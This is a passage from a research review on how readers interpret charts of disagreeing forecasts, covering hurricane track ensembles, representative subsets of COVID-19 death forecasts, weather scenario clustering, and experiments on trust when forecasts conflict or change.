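Individual tracks can also mislead readers into expecting more damage at the places they cross. In a second experiment, Padilla and colleagues showed 43 students two oil rigs about 100 km apart and asked which would suffer more damage. The rig nearer the centre of the forecast was always the better answer, because the storm was more likely to go there. Students chose it 99.7% of the time when a track passed through it, but only 64% of the time when a track passed through the farther rig instead. A third experiment with 35 students also allowed the answer "equal damage". When the track passed through the farther rig, those who still picked one rig chose the nearer one 55% of the time.

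The same thing could happen to a family deciding whether to evacuate. They might leave if a track crosses their town but stay if it passes a few kilometres away, although the danger is nearly the same. Padilla and colleagues therefore suggest using sets of tracks for judgments about patterns or wide areas, but being wary of them when people care about one place.

This evidence bears only indirectly on disagreement between forecasters, because the tracks came from a single system. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Predicted Hurricane Tracks* (Cox, House and Lindell, 2013) describes a program that generates such tracks from one official forecast, moving the storm forward three hours at a time. At each step, the program draws a random change of speed and direction, either from the official forecast's margin of error or from records of storms since 1945. It keeps roughly two-thirds of the tracks inside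 the cone. Another run would put the lines in slightly different places, so the exact position of any one line is due to chance.

A line from a rival forecaster deserves more attention. If one of five independent models sends the storm through a town, that is some evidence that the storm will hit the town, but only weak evidence that the next town along is safer, since every model's path has its own margin of error. Readers probably make a milder form of this mistake with charts of rival forecasts, for instance when one of several epidemic curves touches a hospital's capacity, but we can't tell from these experiments how much milder.

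Readers tend to expect more damage at a place when a forecast track touches it, but explanation reduces this mistake. In *Visual-spatial biases in ensemble cognition* (Padilla, 2018), students saw a map with nine tracks and rated the damage to a single rig on a seven-point scale. Their ratings were 1.7 points higher when a track touched the rig. The difference was just under 1 point among students who first watched a short video about how forecasters produce such maps. It fell to about 0.7 with a longer video that also warned against the mistake and gave viewers practice in avoiding it. After the longer video, 90% of viewers answered a question about the mistake correctly, so many of them understood it and still made it. Few people will watch a three-minute video before looking at a forecast.

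Drawing more tracks helped too, up to a point. The difference fell from 1.7 points with nine tracks to about 1.3 with 17 and 1.2 with 33, probably because each line stood out less. With 65 tracks it rose again to nearly 1.6. Only 42% of the students who saw 65 tracks correctly rejected the statement that the map contained every path the hurricane could take, compared with 63% of those who saw nine. Students who accepted the statement were swayed more by a line that touched the rig.

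## The case for showing a few representative forecasts

When 44 research groups try to predict the same death count, many of their lines on a chart nearly overlap. If one group forecasts 5,000 deaths and another 5,050, readers lose little by seeing only one of the two. A publisher could leave out such near-duplicates and draw a handful of forecasts that show where the full set clusters, where it has gaps and how far it extends. Readers would still see that the forecasters disagree, and they would be able to follow the chart.

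An early version of this argument concerned storm maps. *Uncertainty Visualization by Representative Sampling from Prediction Ensembles* (2017) proposes drawing a carefully chosen subset of the predictions instead of a cone, because readers can mistake a widening cone for a growing storm.

Leaving out near-duplicate forecasts removes information about how many groups share a view. Someone also has to choose which forecasts to show, and that choice might change readers' impressions. The case for a subset therefore depends on the rule for choosing it and on whether readers do better with it than with the full set or a plain average.

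*Striking a Balance* tests both comparisons. It also has the most direct comparison of an average line with all the individual forecasts that were averaged. Zou, Wu and colleagues (2024) first posted the paper as *Designing and Evaluating Sampling Strategies for Multiple-Forecast Visualization (MFV)* and revised it in January 2026.

### Choosing eight lines

People tend to see objects that are close together as a group, which psychologists call the Gestalt principle of proximity. Zou and colleagues reasoned that a computer could do this grouping in advance and save readers the effort. Their method has five steps:

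1. Take each forecast's value at the final date, four weeks ahead, and ignore the path that leads to it.
2. Set a maximum distance, and put neighbouring forecasts in the same cluster if the gap between them is no larger than that.
3. Adjust the distance by hand until there are eight clusters, a number within the range that earlier research had recommended. A forecast with no close neighbour becomes a cluster of its own.
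4. Pick one forecast at random from each cluster and draw its whole path unaltered.
5. Compare several random draws by eye, and keep one whose lines are evenly spread and rarely cross.

The clustering algorithm is DBSCAN. Because each forecast is a single number and a cluster can contain just one forecast, it has the same effect as sorting the forecasts from lowest to highest and splitting the list at its seven widest gaps.

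Suppose ten groups predict 3,000, 4,500, 4,600, 4,700, 4,900, 5,000, 5,100, 6,200, 6,300 and 9,000 deaths, and the maximum distance is 1,000. The forecasts form four clusters: 3,000 alone, the six from 4,500 to 5,100, the pair at 6,200 and 6,300, and 9,000 alone. Drawing one forecast at random from each cluster might give 3,000, 4,900, 6,300 and 9,000.

Those four lines show the full range and the wide gaps, but not the concentration of forecasts around 5,000. The two outliers make up half the lines, although they were only a fifth of the forecasts, and the average rises from 5,330 to 5,800. Zou and colleagues favoured outliers to draw attention to the full spread. The rule would probably have kept a line for Karlen-pypm both when it alone was right about the Delta wave and when it was badly wrong.

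The method has two other weaknesses. First, it can group very different forecasts if the gaps between neighbors are small. Forecasts spaced 100 deaths apart from 4,000 to 6,000 would form one cluster, and a single line from anywhere in that range would represent all of them. Second, it compares forecasts only on the last date. A forecast that peaks at 12,000 deaths in week two and falls back to 5,000 would share a cluster with one that stays at 5,000 throughout, although a hospital would prepare for them very differently.

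To use the earlier weeks as well, the researchers designed a second display, a clustered-path chart. It groups the forecasts separately at each week, replaces each group with its mean, and joins two means with a straight line if any forecast moves from one group to the other. This shows more of the disagreement in the earlier weeks, but the lines no longer belong to particular forecasters. Where lines meet at a mean, a reader can follow one set of forecasts up to that point and a different set after it, and so trace a path that nobody predicted.

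### Eight charts and five moments in the pandemic

The two experiments tested eight displays between them:

- a line for the mean of the forecasts, with no sign of uncertainty
- an interval plot with a 95% band
- a violin plot
- a density plot, which also shows how the forecasts are distributed at each date
- every forecast as its own line
- eight representative forecasts
- a clustered-path chart with darker lines where more forecasts run, and bars for the range within each cluster
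- a plain clustered-path chart without the shading or the bars.

None of the charts showed the average on top of the individual forecasts. The researchers made each chart from real forecasts of weekly US deaths in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, but told participants only that the data concerned "a type of disease", so that memories of the pandemic would not affect their answers. They removed the Hub's combined forecasts and picked five dates by hand to cover different relationships between forecast and outcome.

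| Forecast date | Number of forecasts | Outcome four weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| 14 November 2020 | 43 | Outside the 95% band |
| 2 January 2021 | 39 | Contrasted with the forecasts |
| 8 May 2021 | 44 | Matched the forecasts |
| 13 November 2021 | 24 | Contrasted with the forecasts |
| 16 April 2022 | 30 | Contrasted with the forecasts |

Each participant saw one type of display for all five dates, in random order. For each date they gave a best guess and a range, rated their trust in the chart, and then learned the outcome and rated their surprise. At the end they rated how demanding the task was, explained in writing how they chose their ranges, and took a four-question graph-reading test.

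The analysis of the first experiment included 695 American adults, with about 100 in each of seven groups. None of these groups saw the plain clustered-path chart. The analysis of the second experiment included 389 new participants in four groups. One group saw every forecast, one saw the eight representative forecasts, one saw the plain clustered-path chart and one saw the violin plot.

### The average line against every forecast

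People who saw only the average forecast guessed the outcome about as accurately as people who saw every forecast. Their best guesses missed by 4.2 pixels more, against a baseline of 93 pixels, and chance could easily produce that difference. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 5 pixels better to 14 pixels worse, so seeing only the average could still make guesses modestly less accurate.

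People who saw only the average expected less uncertainty than people who saw every forecast, drawing ranges about 90 pixels high instead of 159. The odds that their range contained the outcome were about one-sixth as high (a coefficient of −1.74, read as the logarithm of an odds ratio). For a typical participant and date, the fitted model implies that the range contained the outcome about 16% of the time with the average alone and about 52% with every forecast on the chart. People who saw the average were also 9.6 points more surprised by the outcome on the 100-point scale.

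An average line shows where the forecasts are centred but not how widely they spread, which may explain this pattern. The written answers support that explanation. Two coders judged that 58% of participants who saw every forecast had used the forecasts on the chart to set their range, compared with 25% of those who saw the average. Others relied on the past death counts or on a guess, or wrote something too vague to classify.

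Adding a 95% band restored nearly all the missing width. People who saw this interval plot drew ranges only 5 pixels narrower than people who saw every forecast, a difference well within chance. However, the odds that their ranges contained the outcome were still only 0.55 times as high, so they must have placed them less accurately. They may have centred their ranges on the middle line, while people who saw separate forecasts may have shifted theirs towards a cluster or an outlier.

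Only one experiment, with about 100 people in each group, compared showing the average forecast with showing every forecast. The second experiment did not include the average line.

### Eight forecasts against all of them

The table compares each display with the same experiment's chart of all the forecasts. An asterisk marks a difference with a p-value below 0.05, meaning a gap at least that large would arise less than 5% of the time if the displays had the same effect.

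| Display | Point error (pixels) | Range width (pixels) | Odds ratio for containing the outcome | Surprise (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1: every forecast** | 92.9 | 158.8 | 1 | 47.0 |
| Average line | +4.2 | −68.4* | 0.18* | +9.6* |
| Interval plot | +3.3 | −5.2 | 0.55* | +5.7* |
| Violin plot | +3.8 | −33.4* | 0.39* | +11.5* |
| Density plot | +10.4* | −24.7* | 0.38* | +11.2* |
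| Shaded clustered paths | +7.4 | −4.4 | 0.59* | +6.1* |
| Eight forecasts | −14.7* | +5.0 | 1.38 | −9.0* |
| **Experiment 2: every forecast** | 91.5 | 159.7 | 1 | 46.5 |
| Eight forecasts | −10.0* | +5.6 | 1.32 | −8.6* |
| Plain clustered paths | −6.0 | +43.0* | 2.25* | −6.7* |
| Violin plot | +0.9 | +3.9 | 0.64* | +8.0* |

Only the display of eight representative forecasts had a significantly lower point error than the full chart. The error fell by 14.7 pixels, or 16%, in the first experiment (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 24.6, p = 0.003) and by 10.0 pixels, or 11%, in the second (0.05 to 19.9, p = 0.049). These reductions are only 1% to 2% of the height of the chart image. The evidence for a fall in surprise was stronger, with p < 0.001 in both experiments.

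People who saw the subset achieved this through different best guesses, not by hedging. Their ranges were about as wide as those of people who saw every forecast. These ranges contained the outcome slightly more often, but that difference could be due to chance.

The subset's advantage over the average line was even larger. In the first experiment, point error was about 19 pixels lower with the subset, ranges were 73 pixels wider and surprise was nearly 19 points lower. Publishers might therefore gain more from replacing a single line with eight than from thinning out a full chart, although this comparison also comes from one experiment.

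Readers seem to get something from separate lines that violin and density plots do not give them, even though those plots show the shape of the distribution. In the first experiment, people who saw a violin or density plot drew narrower ranges, captured the outcome less often and were more surprised than people who saw every forecast. In the second, people who saw the violin plot drew ranges of normal width but still captured the outcome less often. Some people who saw every forecast said they looked for where the lines bunched, and one imagined the forecasts as hair and followed the "thickest strand".

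The shaded clustered-path chart may have done poorly for a related reason. One participant took the darkest lines as the upper and lower limits of the range, assuming that more agreement meant a higher probability. This was a sensible use of the shading, but it excluded the less popular forecasts on dates when the outcome often contradicted the majority. Zou and colleagues removed the shading for the second experiment, and people who saw the plain version gave ranges that contained the outcome more often than those who saw every forecast did, partly because their ranges were wider.

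### Trust and effort

The next table covers the five trust items, each rated from 1 to 7. The first row for each experiment gives the average ratings for the chart showing every forecast, and the other rows give differences from those averages.

| Display | Trustworthy | Accurate | Fair | Reliable | Understandable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1: every forecast** | 4.78 | 4.68 | 4.99 | 4.72 | 4.84 |
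| Average line | +0.10 | +0.15 | +0.10 | +0.12 | +0.47* |
| Interval plot | +0.18 | +0.20 | +0.09 | +0.22 | +0.30 |
| Violin plot | +0.21 | +0.24 | +0.31* | +0.18 | +0.59* |
| Density plot | +0.08 | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.13 | +0.32 |
| Shaded clustered paths | +0.07 | +0.07 | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.06 |
| Eight forecasts | −0.06 | +0.03 | +0.01 | −0.08 | +0.20 |
| **Experiment 2: every forecast** | 4.88 | 4.83 | 5.22 | 4.72 | 4.91 |
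| Eight forecasts | +0.10 | +0.01 | −0.05 | +0.12 | +0.06 |
| Plain clustered paths | −0.33* | −0.32* | −0.27 | −0.22 | −0.29 |
| Violin plot | −0.11 | −0.06 | −0.22 | +0.02 | +0.11 |

People rated the average line about half a point easier to understand than the full chart. Ratings on the other four items differed by 0.15 points or less. This should somewhat reassure publishers who fear that visible disagreement will ruin readers' trust, or that a bare average will look suspicious. Cutting the forecasts to eight had no clear effect on any trust item in either experiment.

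The plain clustered-path chart was the only display that reduced trust. People rated it about a third of a point less trustworthy and less accurate than the chart of every forecast. It ranked last on all five items, even though its readers captured the outcome most often. The experiment does not show why, but one possible reason is that the chart's zigzag of straight lines looks unlike an ordinary forecast.

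The violin plot ranked first for trust overall in the first experiment. In the second, it ranked last of the three displays used in both experiments, and its advantages in fairness and understandability were no longer significant. Zou and colleagues still suggest violin or interval plots for publishers whose main aim is trust, though their own data support this only weakly. They base the suggestion partly on earlier research that also found high trust in these plots.

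Participants saw the outcome for each date before moving on to the next, so by their third or fourth chart most had seen several forecasts go wrong. This may have made trust ratings for the different displays more similar. It also makes the results a poor guide to a reader's first impression of a single chart in a newspaper.

The average line did not reduce the work either. Participants rated six kinds of demand, including mental effort, time pressure and frustration, on 21-point scales. The average line did not differ significantly from the full chart on any of them, and neither did the interval, violin, density or clustered-path displays. People who saw 24 to 44 lines did not report working harder, which weakens one of the main arguments for a single line, that it spares readers the effort of reconciling dozens of predictions. The task may partly explain this, since everyone had to name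 a range and the average line did not help with that.

In the first experiment, people who saw the eight forecasts reported less effort (by 2.8 points), less mental demand (1.7) and less sense of failure (2.7). None of these differences was significant in the second experiment, and effort was a point higher.

### Who was recruited, and when

The missing effect on effort is a useful check on the other results. Participants in the second experiment were in their mid-thirties on average, like the subset group, which the researchers recruited late for the first experiment. They rated the effort of reading the chart of every forecast at 9.4, compared with 11.5 in the older group that saw the same chart in the first experiment. That difference of about two points could account for most of the subset group's apparent advantage in effort, which suggests that younger participants found the task easier.

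Point error and surprise, by contrast, differed little between the younger and older participants when the chart showed every forecast. The younger participants missed by 91.5 pixels and the older ones by 92.9, and their surprise scores differed by half a point. The change in who took part therefore probably doesn't explain the subset's advantage in the first experiment.

In the second experiment, though, the p-value for point error was just below the usual threshold. The first experiment included 90 comparisons with the chart of every forecast (15 measures for each of six displays), and the second included 45. The p-values aren't corrected for this, so two or three of the 45 could fall below 0.05 by chance. In the subset's favour, the researchers designed the second experiment to check this result, and the two estimates of 14.7 and 10.0 pixels are well within sampling error of each other.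 The researchers also accepted some sloppy answers to an attention check that asked for the word "charts". When they excluded people who had written other words beginning with "c", the p-value fell to 0.033. They still advise caution about the result.

People who did better on the graph-reading test made more accurate predictions, felt less surprise and trusted the charts less. The researchers found no sign that the effect of the display depended on this skill, so the subset's advantage does not seem to be limited to skilled chart readers. But a four-question test could easily miss a moderate difference.

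### When the forecasters are wrong

The choice of dates is a harder problem. In four of the five data sets the outcome contradicted the forecasts, and in one of those it fell outside the 95% band. Such cases are good for revealing overconfidence, but they also favour any display that draws readers away from the consensus. The subset does this when it gives an outlier as many lines as a large cluster.

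In the ten-forecast example, suppose readers guess the average height of the lines they see, which is 5,330 with all ten forecasts and 5,800 with the four representatives. If 7,000 people die, readers of the subset miss by 1,200 and readers of the full chart by 1,670. If 5,000 die, as the largest cluster predicted, readers of the subset miss by 800 and readers of the full chart by 330. Real readers probably don't average the lines so mechanically, but any pull towards the outliers would have a similar effect.

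A publisher therefore needs to know how the subset performs in ordinary weeks. The experiments include only one, in May 2021. Zou and colleagues report that all the displays did relatively well then because readers could follow the middle of the forecasts. One date is not enough to tell whether the subset made readers' predictions slightly worse.

The second experiment does not solve this problem, because it used the same five dates and the same pictures. Each picture also showed one random draw, which the researchers had selected by eye. A different draw from the same clusters might have placed the lines closer to the outcome or further from it. The statistical model allowed some dates to be harder to predict than others, but assumed each display had the same effect on every date. Its p-values are therefore much weaker evidence about new forecasts than about new participants looking at these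 charts.

The subset also loses some of the full set's shape, which it is meant to preserve. In the climate experiment by Zou and colleagues, which chose its nine models by a different rule, people were better at recognising evenly spread and two-cluster sets when they saw all 22 models. Even a carefully chosen subset may therefore help readers guess the outcome on certain dates but give them a poorer picture of how the forecasts disagree.

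Zou and colleagues recommend the eight-forecast display when a publisher has no more specific aim, especially for frequently updated forecasts, because repeated surprises might reduce trust. They prefer the plain clustered-path chart when people must prepare for both high and low extremes. They advise against drawing every forecast because the lines cover one another. This advice rests as much on conventions of good chart design as on their results, since the chart showing every forecast did better than the average, interval, violin and density displays on range accuracy and surprise.

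### Scenarios in weather forecasting

US weather forecasters already use a version of this compromise. *2026 Ensemble Clustering and Sensitivity Analysis (ECSA) Testbed Final Report* (Coleman, 2026) describes a week-long trial at the Weather Prediction Center, part of the National Weather Service. Its 32 participants and facilitators worked through two recent winter storms as if the storms had not yet happened. Software sorted about 100 weather-model runs from American, Canadian and European systems into four clusters, which the forecasters treated as scenarios and turned into public messages. The trial did not test how the public reacted, so it offers evidence about choosing scenarios but only indirect evidence about their effects on readers.

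The participants were poor at picking the right scenario. Three days before the January storm, the cluster with the most votes, eight, had the largest errors for both the upper-air pattern and precipitation. Six days before the February storm, an outlying cluster was by far the most accurate about the upper-air pattern, with an average error of 24 metres in the height of a standard pressure level, against 40 to 65 metres for the others. Forecasters who described only the larger clusters would have misled the public.

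These cases lend some support to giving a small cluster its own line, though two storms are far too few to show how often the outlier is right. Coleman warns that the largest cluster is not necessarily the most likely, because nobody has adjusted the combined runs so that a cluster's share of them matches its probability. In the February exercise, one cluster held 63% of the runs, but the European system's runs were so tightly packed that a group of forecasters suspected overconfidence and gave the cluster less weight.

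The trial also showed a problem with fixing the number of clusters in advance. The software always makes four, because that number gives the best average scores. In the January storm, temperatures within some clusters differed by 8 to 10°F, and at some locations the runs in a single cluster split into two groups. The software had merged physically different storms into one scenario, so the scenario's average, like the average forecast of 500 hospital patients, was an outcome that no group predicted. Showing one real forecast from each cluster, as in *Striking a Balance*, avoids presenting a storm that no run predicted, but it still leaves out the other storm in a merged cluster.

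The variable the software uses to group forecasts also matters. The forecasters assigned to New York could use only clusters based on the upper-air pattern. By three days before the February storm, those clusters looked almost the same but implied very different precipitation. Similarly, an epidemic chart that groups forecasts by deaths in week four could hide differences in the week-two peak that a hospital manager needs to know about.

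Coleman advises forecasters to describe two or three plausible scenarios and their effects when none is clearly the most likely, and to avoid attaching precise percentages to them. Five days before the January storm, half the groups in the trial left scenarios out of their graphics and instead showed the public the probability of exceeding a given amount. Some thought there were still too many possible outcomes to reduce to two or three, and others thought the mix of snow, sleet and freezing rain was too complicated to explain with scenarios.

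## Whether visible disagreement lowers trust

In October 2016, meteorologists warned western Washington State to expect destructive winds of historic strength on a Saturday. By late Friday an extreme storm was becoming less likely, but they did not immediately tone down the public forecast. Saturday was windy but not extreme, and critics around the country called the forecast a gross exaggeration. Burgeno and Joslyn (2020) argue in *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* that the forecasters were trying to keep the public's trust by staying consistent, but may have damaged it instead.

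Experiments suggest that readers can lose trust when forecasters visibly contradict one another at the same time, but that the loss is often small and a wrong forecast usually lowers trust more. Publishers also worry about this loss, and showing a single average could prevent it, at least until the average turns out wrong.

### From one forecast to fifteen

Padilla and colleagues ran three online experiments on trust in COVID-19 death forecasts, with 1,299 US residents in all. The first two took place in November 2021 and used that month's real forecasts. Each participant saw 16 charts in random order. One showed the median forecast as a single line, 14 showed between two and 15 research groups' forecasts, and one was an interval plot with a 95% band. Participants rated how trustworthy each chart was "as a whole" from 0 to 100. They then predicted whether deaths would rise, fall or stay the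 same over the next two weeks, or said they were unsure.

The 200 people in the first experiment saw lines that covered the full range of available forecasts, from the most optimistic to the most pessimistic. This range was wider than the 95% band in the interval plot, so the comparison between them was unfair. The second experiment, with 299 people, therefore used forecasts that roughly filled the band. One group saw only these forecasts, while two other groups also saw a best-case or worst-case line on every chart.

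The table compares some of the charts with the interval plot. The researchers scored predictions of "decrease" as −1, "stay the same" as 0 and "increase" as 1, and left out unsure answers. Deaths fell by 32%, so a more negative figure means better predictions. The trust figures for the second experiment come from the group that saw no extreme line, and the prediction figures combine all three groups.

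| Chart | Trust, experiment 1 | Trust, experiment 2 | Prediction, experiment 1 | Prediction, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval plot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Median line | −10.5 | −9.1 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| 2 forecasts | −35.9 | −21.6 | −0.12 | −0.67 |
| 4 forecasts | −25.3 | −16.9 | +0.05 | −0.58 |
| 5 forecasts | −26.4 | −11.8 | −0.68 | −0.75 |
| 6 forecasts | −22.4 | −13.0 | −0.19 | −0.84 |
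| 7 forecasts | −23.2 | −11.7 | −0.45 | −0.79 |
| 9 forecasts | −19.5 | −13.6 | −0.54 | −0.85 |
| 15 forecasts | −18.6 | −19.5 | −0.49 | −0.86 |

Trust fell sharply when people saw two forecast lines instead of one, by 25 points in the first experiment and by about half that in the second. Two lines also left more people unsure which way deaths would go. Of the 99 people in the second experiment who saw no extreme line, 49 were unsure when they looked at two forecasts, compared with six when they looked at the median.

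Trust partly recovered when charts showed more forecasts. In the first experiment, people trusted nine forecasts 16 points more than two, but still 9 points less than the median line. Adding lines beyond nine made little difference. In the second experiment, people trusted charts with five to ten lines only 3 to 5 points less than the median line, and those differences could be due to chance.

Padilla and colleagues conclude that trust levels off at around six to nine forecasts, but that range is approximate. In the first experiment, trust in nine forecasts did not differ significantly from trust in six, but it was significantly higher (by less than 4 points) than trust in seven or eight. A gradual rise with some noise would produce a similar pattern. In the second experiment, trust levelled off at seven forecasts for the group with a best-case line and at five for the group with a worst-case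 line. The group with no extreme line showed no clear plateau. Its trust was highest at seven forecasts, and at 15 it was almost as low as at two.

The later drop may have occurred because the lines were hard to tell apart. When asked to count the lines, 99% of that group could count eight to within one, but only 29% could count 15. In the first experiment, where the lines were further apart, 70% of people who saw grey lines and 91% of those who saw coloured ones could count 15. A publisher should therefore probably consider how many lines readers can tell apart on a particular chart, and treat six to nine as a starting point.

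The forecasts also changed along with the number of lines. The researchers made only one set of forecasts for each number, so the effect of the number can't be separated from the effect of the particular forecasts they added. In the first experiment, predictions improved greatly between four lines and five, then got much worse with six. A particular forecast probably caused that jump. The researchers also started with the extremes and added lines between them, so the charts with the fewest lines probably showed the sharpest disagreement. The steep fall from one line to two may therefore be a reaction to sharper disagreement than most real charts would show.

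The procedure probably also exaggerated the differences. Participants saw all 16 charts and read an instruction to "try to use the entire scale", which gave them reason to compare the charts. When Zou and colleagues showed each person only one type of display, people trusted the average line and the full set of forecasts about equally.

Participants' reasons for their ratings help explain the dip at two lines. About 39% said that the number of forecasts affected their ratings. Of all participants, 14% wrote that more forecasts made them trust a chart more, and 6% wrote the opposite. One person trusted a graph if it "shows a great number of different models or only shows a single model". To this participant, a single line looked certain and many lines looked like thorough research, but two lines give neither impression.

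Few of the participants' common explanations for the disagreement involved incompetence. About 34% thought that the groups used different models or assumptions, 25% different data and 21% different variables. Thirty-five people thought that each forecast used data from different states, although the label said that the forecasts were for the whole country.

### High trust and poor predictions

The interval plot was the most trusted chart in the first experiment and, in the second, among the group shown no extreme line. But it and the median line were among the worst charts for predictions. In the second experiment, people who saw either one were less likely to expect the fall in deaths than people who saw three or more forecasts. They were also rarely unsure, with only five of the 99 people who saw the plain interval plot in doubt.

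This apparently serious warning for publishers comes from forecasts made on a single date, 13 November 2021, which both experiments used. Zou and colleagues also used that date and classed it as one when the outcome contrasted with the forecasts. Readers who followed the median closely would probably have missed the fall in deaths, though doing so would have served them well on a date when the median was right. Given the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's record, it is sensible for readers to trust its combined forecast more than any two of its component models.

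The third experiment gives better evidence of misplaced trust, because it doesn't depend on how the forecast turned out. In February 2022, the researchers showed 800 people the same interval plot but told different groups that the band was a 25%, 50%, 95% or 99% confidence interval. Average trust was 51, 53, 70 and 67 out of 100, respectively. Printing the percentage on the chart as well as in the caption made no difference.

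It isn't obvious how much readers should have trusted each chart. A 50% band that contains the outcome half the time is labelled as accurately as a 95% band that contains it 95% of the time. But if the bands are equally wide, a forecast with a 25% label is far less useful than one with a 95% label, because the forecaster expects the outcome to fall outside the 25% band three times in four. Readers' trust ratings differed between the 50% and 95% labels but not between the 25% and 50% labels. Even with the 25% label, readers trusted the chart about as much as the most trusted sets of lines in the earlier experiments.

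Part of the interval plot's appeal also depends on showing no disagreement. When the researchers drew a best-case line on every chart, the interval plot scored significantly higher than only two of the other charts. Without an added line, five of 99 people were unsure about the trend in the interval plot, compared with 24 of 100 with the best-case line and 20 of 100 with a worst-case line. Readers can accept the range when they see only the band, but a line that leaves the band shows them that at least one forecaster disagrees.

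### Experts who disagree and experts who agree on a range

Shared uncertainty and disagreement can cover the same range. Two risk-modelling firms might both put a house's yearly chance of flooding between 0.5% and 2%, or one might say 0.5% and the other 2%. The firms agree on an imprecise answer in the first case but give precise, conflicting answers in the second.

*Conflict aversion* (Smithson, 1999) reports three studies in which people generally preferred two vague sources that agreed to two precise ones that conflicted. They also thought the conflicting sources were less credible. Smithson offers two explanations. One is that people take a contradiction as a sign that a source may be incompetent or dishonest. The other is that people can accept a shared range without rejecting anyone's view, but have to disagree with at least one expert when two give different figures.

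The preference was strong when the possible outcome was good. When the outcome was bad, people were split almost evenly, and when a bad outcome was very likely they tended to prefer disagreement, perhaps because one of the experts still offered some hope. Their judgments of credibility did not change in this way. Readers of a grim epidemic forecast might therefore be glad to see an optimistic line and still think less of the forecasters for disagreeing.

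The same contrast appears, less clearly, among professionals. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, asked 80 US insurers to set premiums for floods, hurricanes and house fires that would cost $100,000 per damaged home. Two modelling firms supplied the probabilities. They either agreed on 1%, agreed on a range from 0.5% to 2%, or disagreed, with one giving 0.5% and the other 2%.

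For one-year contracts, average premiums were 25% higher with the shared range and 30% higher with the conflict than with the agreed 1%. Averaging 0.5% and 2% gives 1.25%, so insurers could have charged a quarter more without disliking uncertainty. Comparing the shared range with the conflict is fairer because both have the same average. Premiums were 4.5% higher with the conflict than with the shared range, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

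The result also varied by hazard. Insurers charged 8.5% more for conflict than for imprecision when covering floods and 13.9% more when covering hurricanes, but neither difference was statistically significant. For fires they charged 8.3% less, which was barely significant. The study is therefore only weak evidence that professionals penalise conflict more than imprecision.

The insurers seemed to think less of the firms when their forecasts conflicted. When the two firms agreed on 1%, all the insurers in the flood scenario considered them competent, but only 76% did when the firms conflicted. The figure fell from 88% to 69% for hurricanes and from 66% to 60% for fires. Cabantous and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that people blame the experts when their answers conflict, but blame the difficulty of the task when the experts are all vague.

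Whether people expect disagreement may matter too. Insurers have long records of house fires, and 70% of them saw nothing unusual when the firms agreed on a precise probability of fire, compared with only 20% when the firms conflicted. For hurricanes, the answers barely depended on whether the firms agreed. Readers who already know that a subject is hard to predict may also be less troubled by disagreement about it. But the fire results don't fully fit this explanation, since perceived competence fell least for fire, where conflict looked most unusual.

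How strongly people avoid conflicting information depends largely on whether they can compare it with a vague range. In *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information*, participants chose between a small certain sum and a larger uncertain one. Their choices were much the same whether the uncertainty came from conflicting sources or from a vague range. But when they had to choose between the two kinds of uncertainty, they overwhelmingly avoided the conflict. Dan, Sanghvi and Levy (2023), in *Preference Reversal in Informationally-Conflicted Decisions*, describe a design of this kind, in which people choose between a certain $5 and gambles worth up to $120. In one version, one source gives a 25% chance of winning and another gives 75%. In the matching version, the chance is somewhere between 25% and 75%.

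This may help explain why Padilla and colleagues found large differences in trust while Zou and colleagues found almost none. People prefer forecasts that don't conflict when they can compare them with ones that do, but they may treat conflict as ordinary uncertainty when it is all they see. Most newspaper readers are closer to the second situation, although someone who checks several weather apps compares forecasts all the time.

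Conflict can also distort how much weight people give each source. Baillon et al. (2012) found that people give extra weight to sources who express certainty. When a chart shows several forecasters, a confident one may therefore influence readers more than the cautious ones do, whether or not the confidence is justified.

When a publisher combines conflicting forecasts into one range, the forecasters appear to agree on an imprecise estimate when they actually disagree. Readers may well find them more credible as a result.

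### Two snow forecasts at once

Most of these experiments stop before the outcome is known, but Su, Burgeno and Joslyn (2021), in *The Effects of Consistency among Simultaneous Forecasts on Weather-Related Decisions*, measured trust both before and after that point. They asked 349 psychology students to advise schools whether to close because of snow. On each of 24 occasions, the students saw forecasts from two fictitious weather services side by side. They lost two points if they closed a school, and six if they kept it open and at least six inches of snow fell.

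The analysis covered 16 of the 24 occasions. The two services agreed exactly on half of these and differed by two inches on the rest, with one forecast above the six-inch threshold and the other below it. The researchers tracked trust in one of the services, which was exactly right half the time whether or not the other agreed with it.

Before the students knew how much snow had fallen, their trust in this service averaged 3.11 on a six-point scale when the two forecasts agreed and 2.95 when they did not. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. Disagreement had a larger effect on the students' confidence in their own decisions, which averaged 3.27 when the forecasts agreed and 2.93 when they did not.

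After readers learned the outcome, their trust depended far more on whether the service had been right than on whether its forecasts had agreed. Trust averaged 3.51 when the service had been right and 2.40 when it had been wrong, a gap of 1.11 points, or about seven times the earlier gap between agreement and disagreement. Agreement no longer raised trust overall.

When the service was wrong, students trusted it slightly more if the other service had disagreed (2.49) than if both had made the same mistake (2.31), even though the other service was exactly right in those cases of disagreement. Su and colleagues suggest that the disagreement had prepared the students for a miss. The students thought a wider range of snowfall was possible when the forecasts differed (3.2 inches) than when they agreed (2.7 inches), so an error may have seemed less of a failure.

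The students' own estimates stayed close to the average of the two conflicting forecasts, leaning very slightly towards the higher one, and they recommended closing more often when the forecasts differed (63% of the time, against 57%). Disagreement thus made them a little less trusting and a little more careful. But they never saw a ready-made average, and the two forecasts they saw were never more than two inches of snow apart. More forecasts with a wider range might have had a different effect.

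### One forecast that changes

A forecaster can also disagree with its own earlier forecast. Burgeno and Joslyn used the same school-closure task in three experiments with 683 students after exclusions, but had a single service forecast Wednesday's snow on Monday and again on Tuesday. Comparing the two kinds of disagreement is useful because readers can attribute a change over time to one source, but can't tell which source is at fault when several disagree at once.

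Changing the forecast lowered trust in all three experiments, and a wrong forecast lowered it more. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation, was between 0.69 and 0.79 for a wrong forecast, and 0.24, 0.34 and 0.61 for a changed one.

The third experiment gives the fairest comparison between changing a forecast and getting it wrong, because every change and every error was two inches and crossed the closure threshold. Trust averaged 3.45 for accurate forecasts and 3.00 for inaccurate ones, compared with 3.40 for steady forecasts and 3.05 for changed ones, so changing a forecast lowered trust almost as much as getting it wrong. But the experiment may understate how much errors lower trust, because half of the wrong Tuesday forecasts followed a Monday forecast that had been right.

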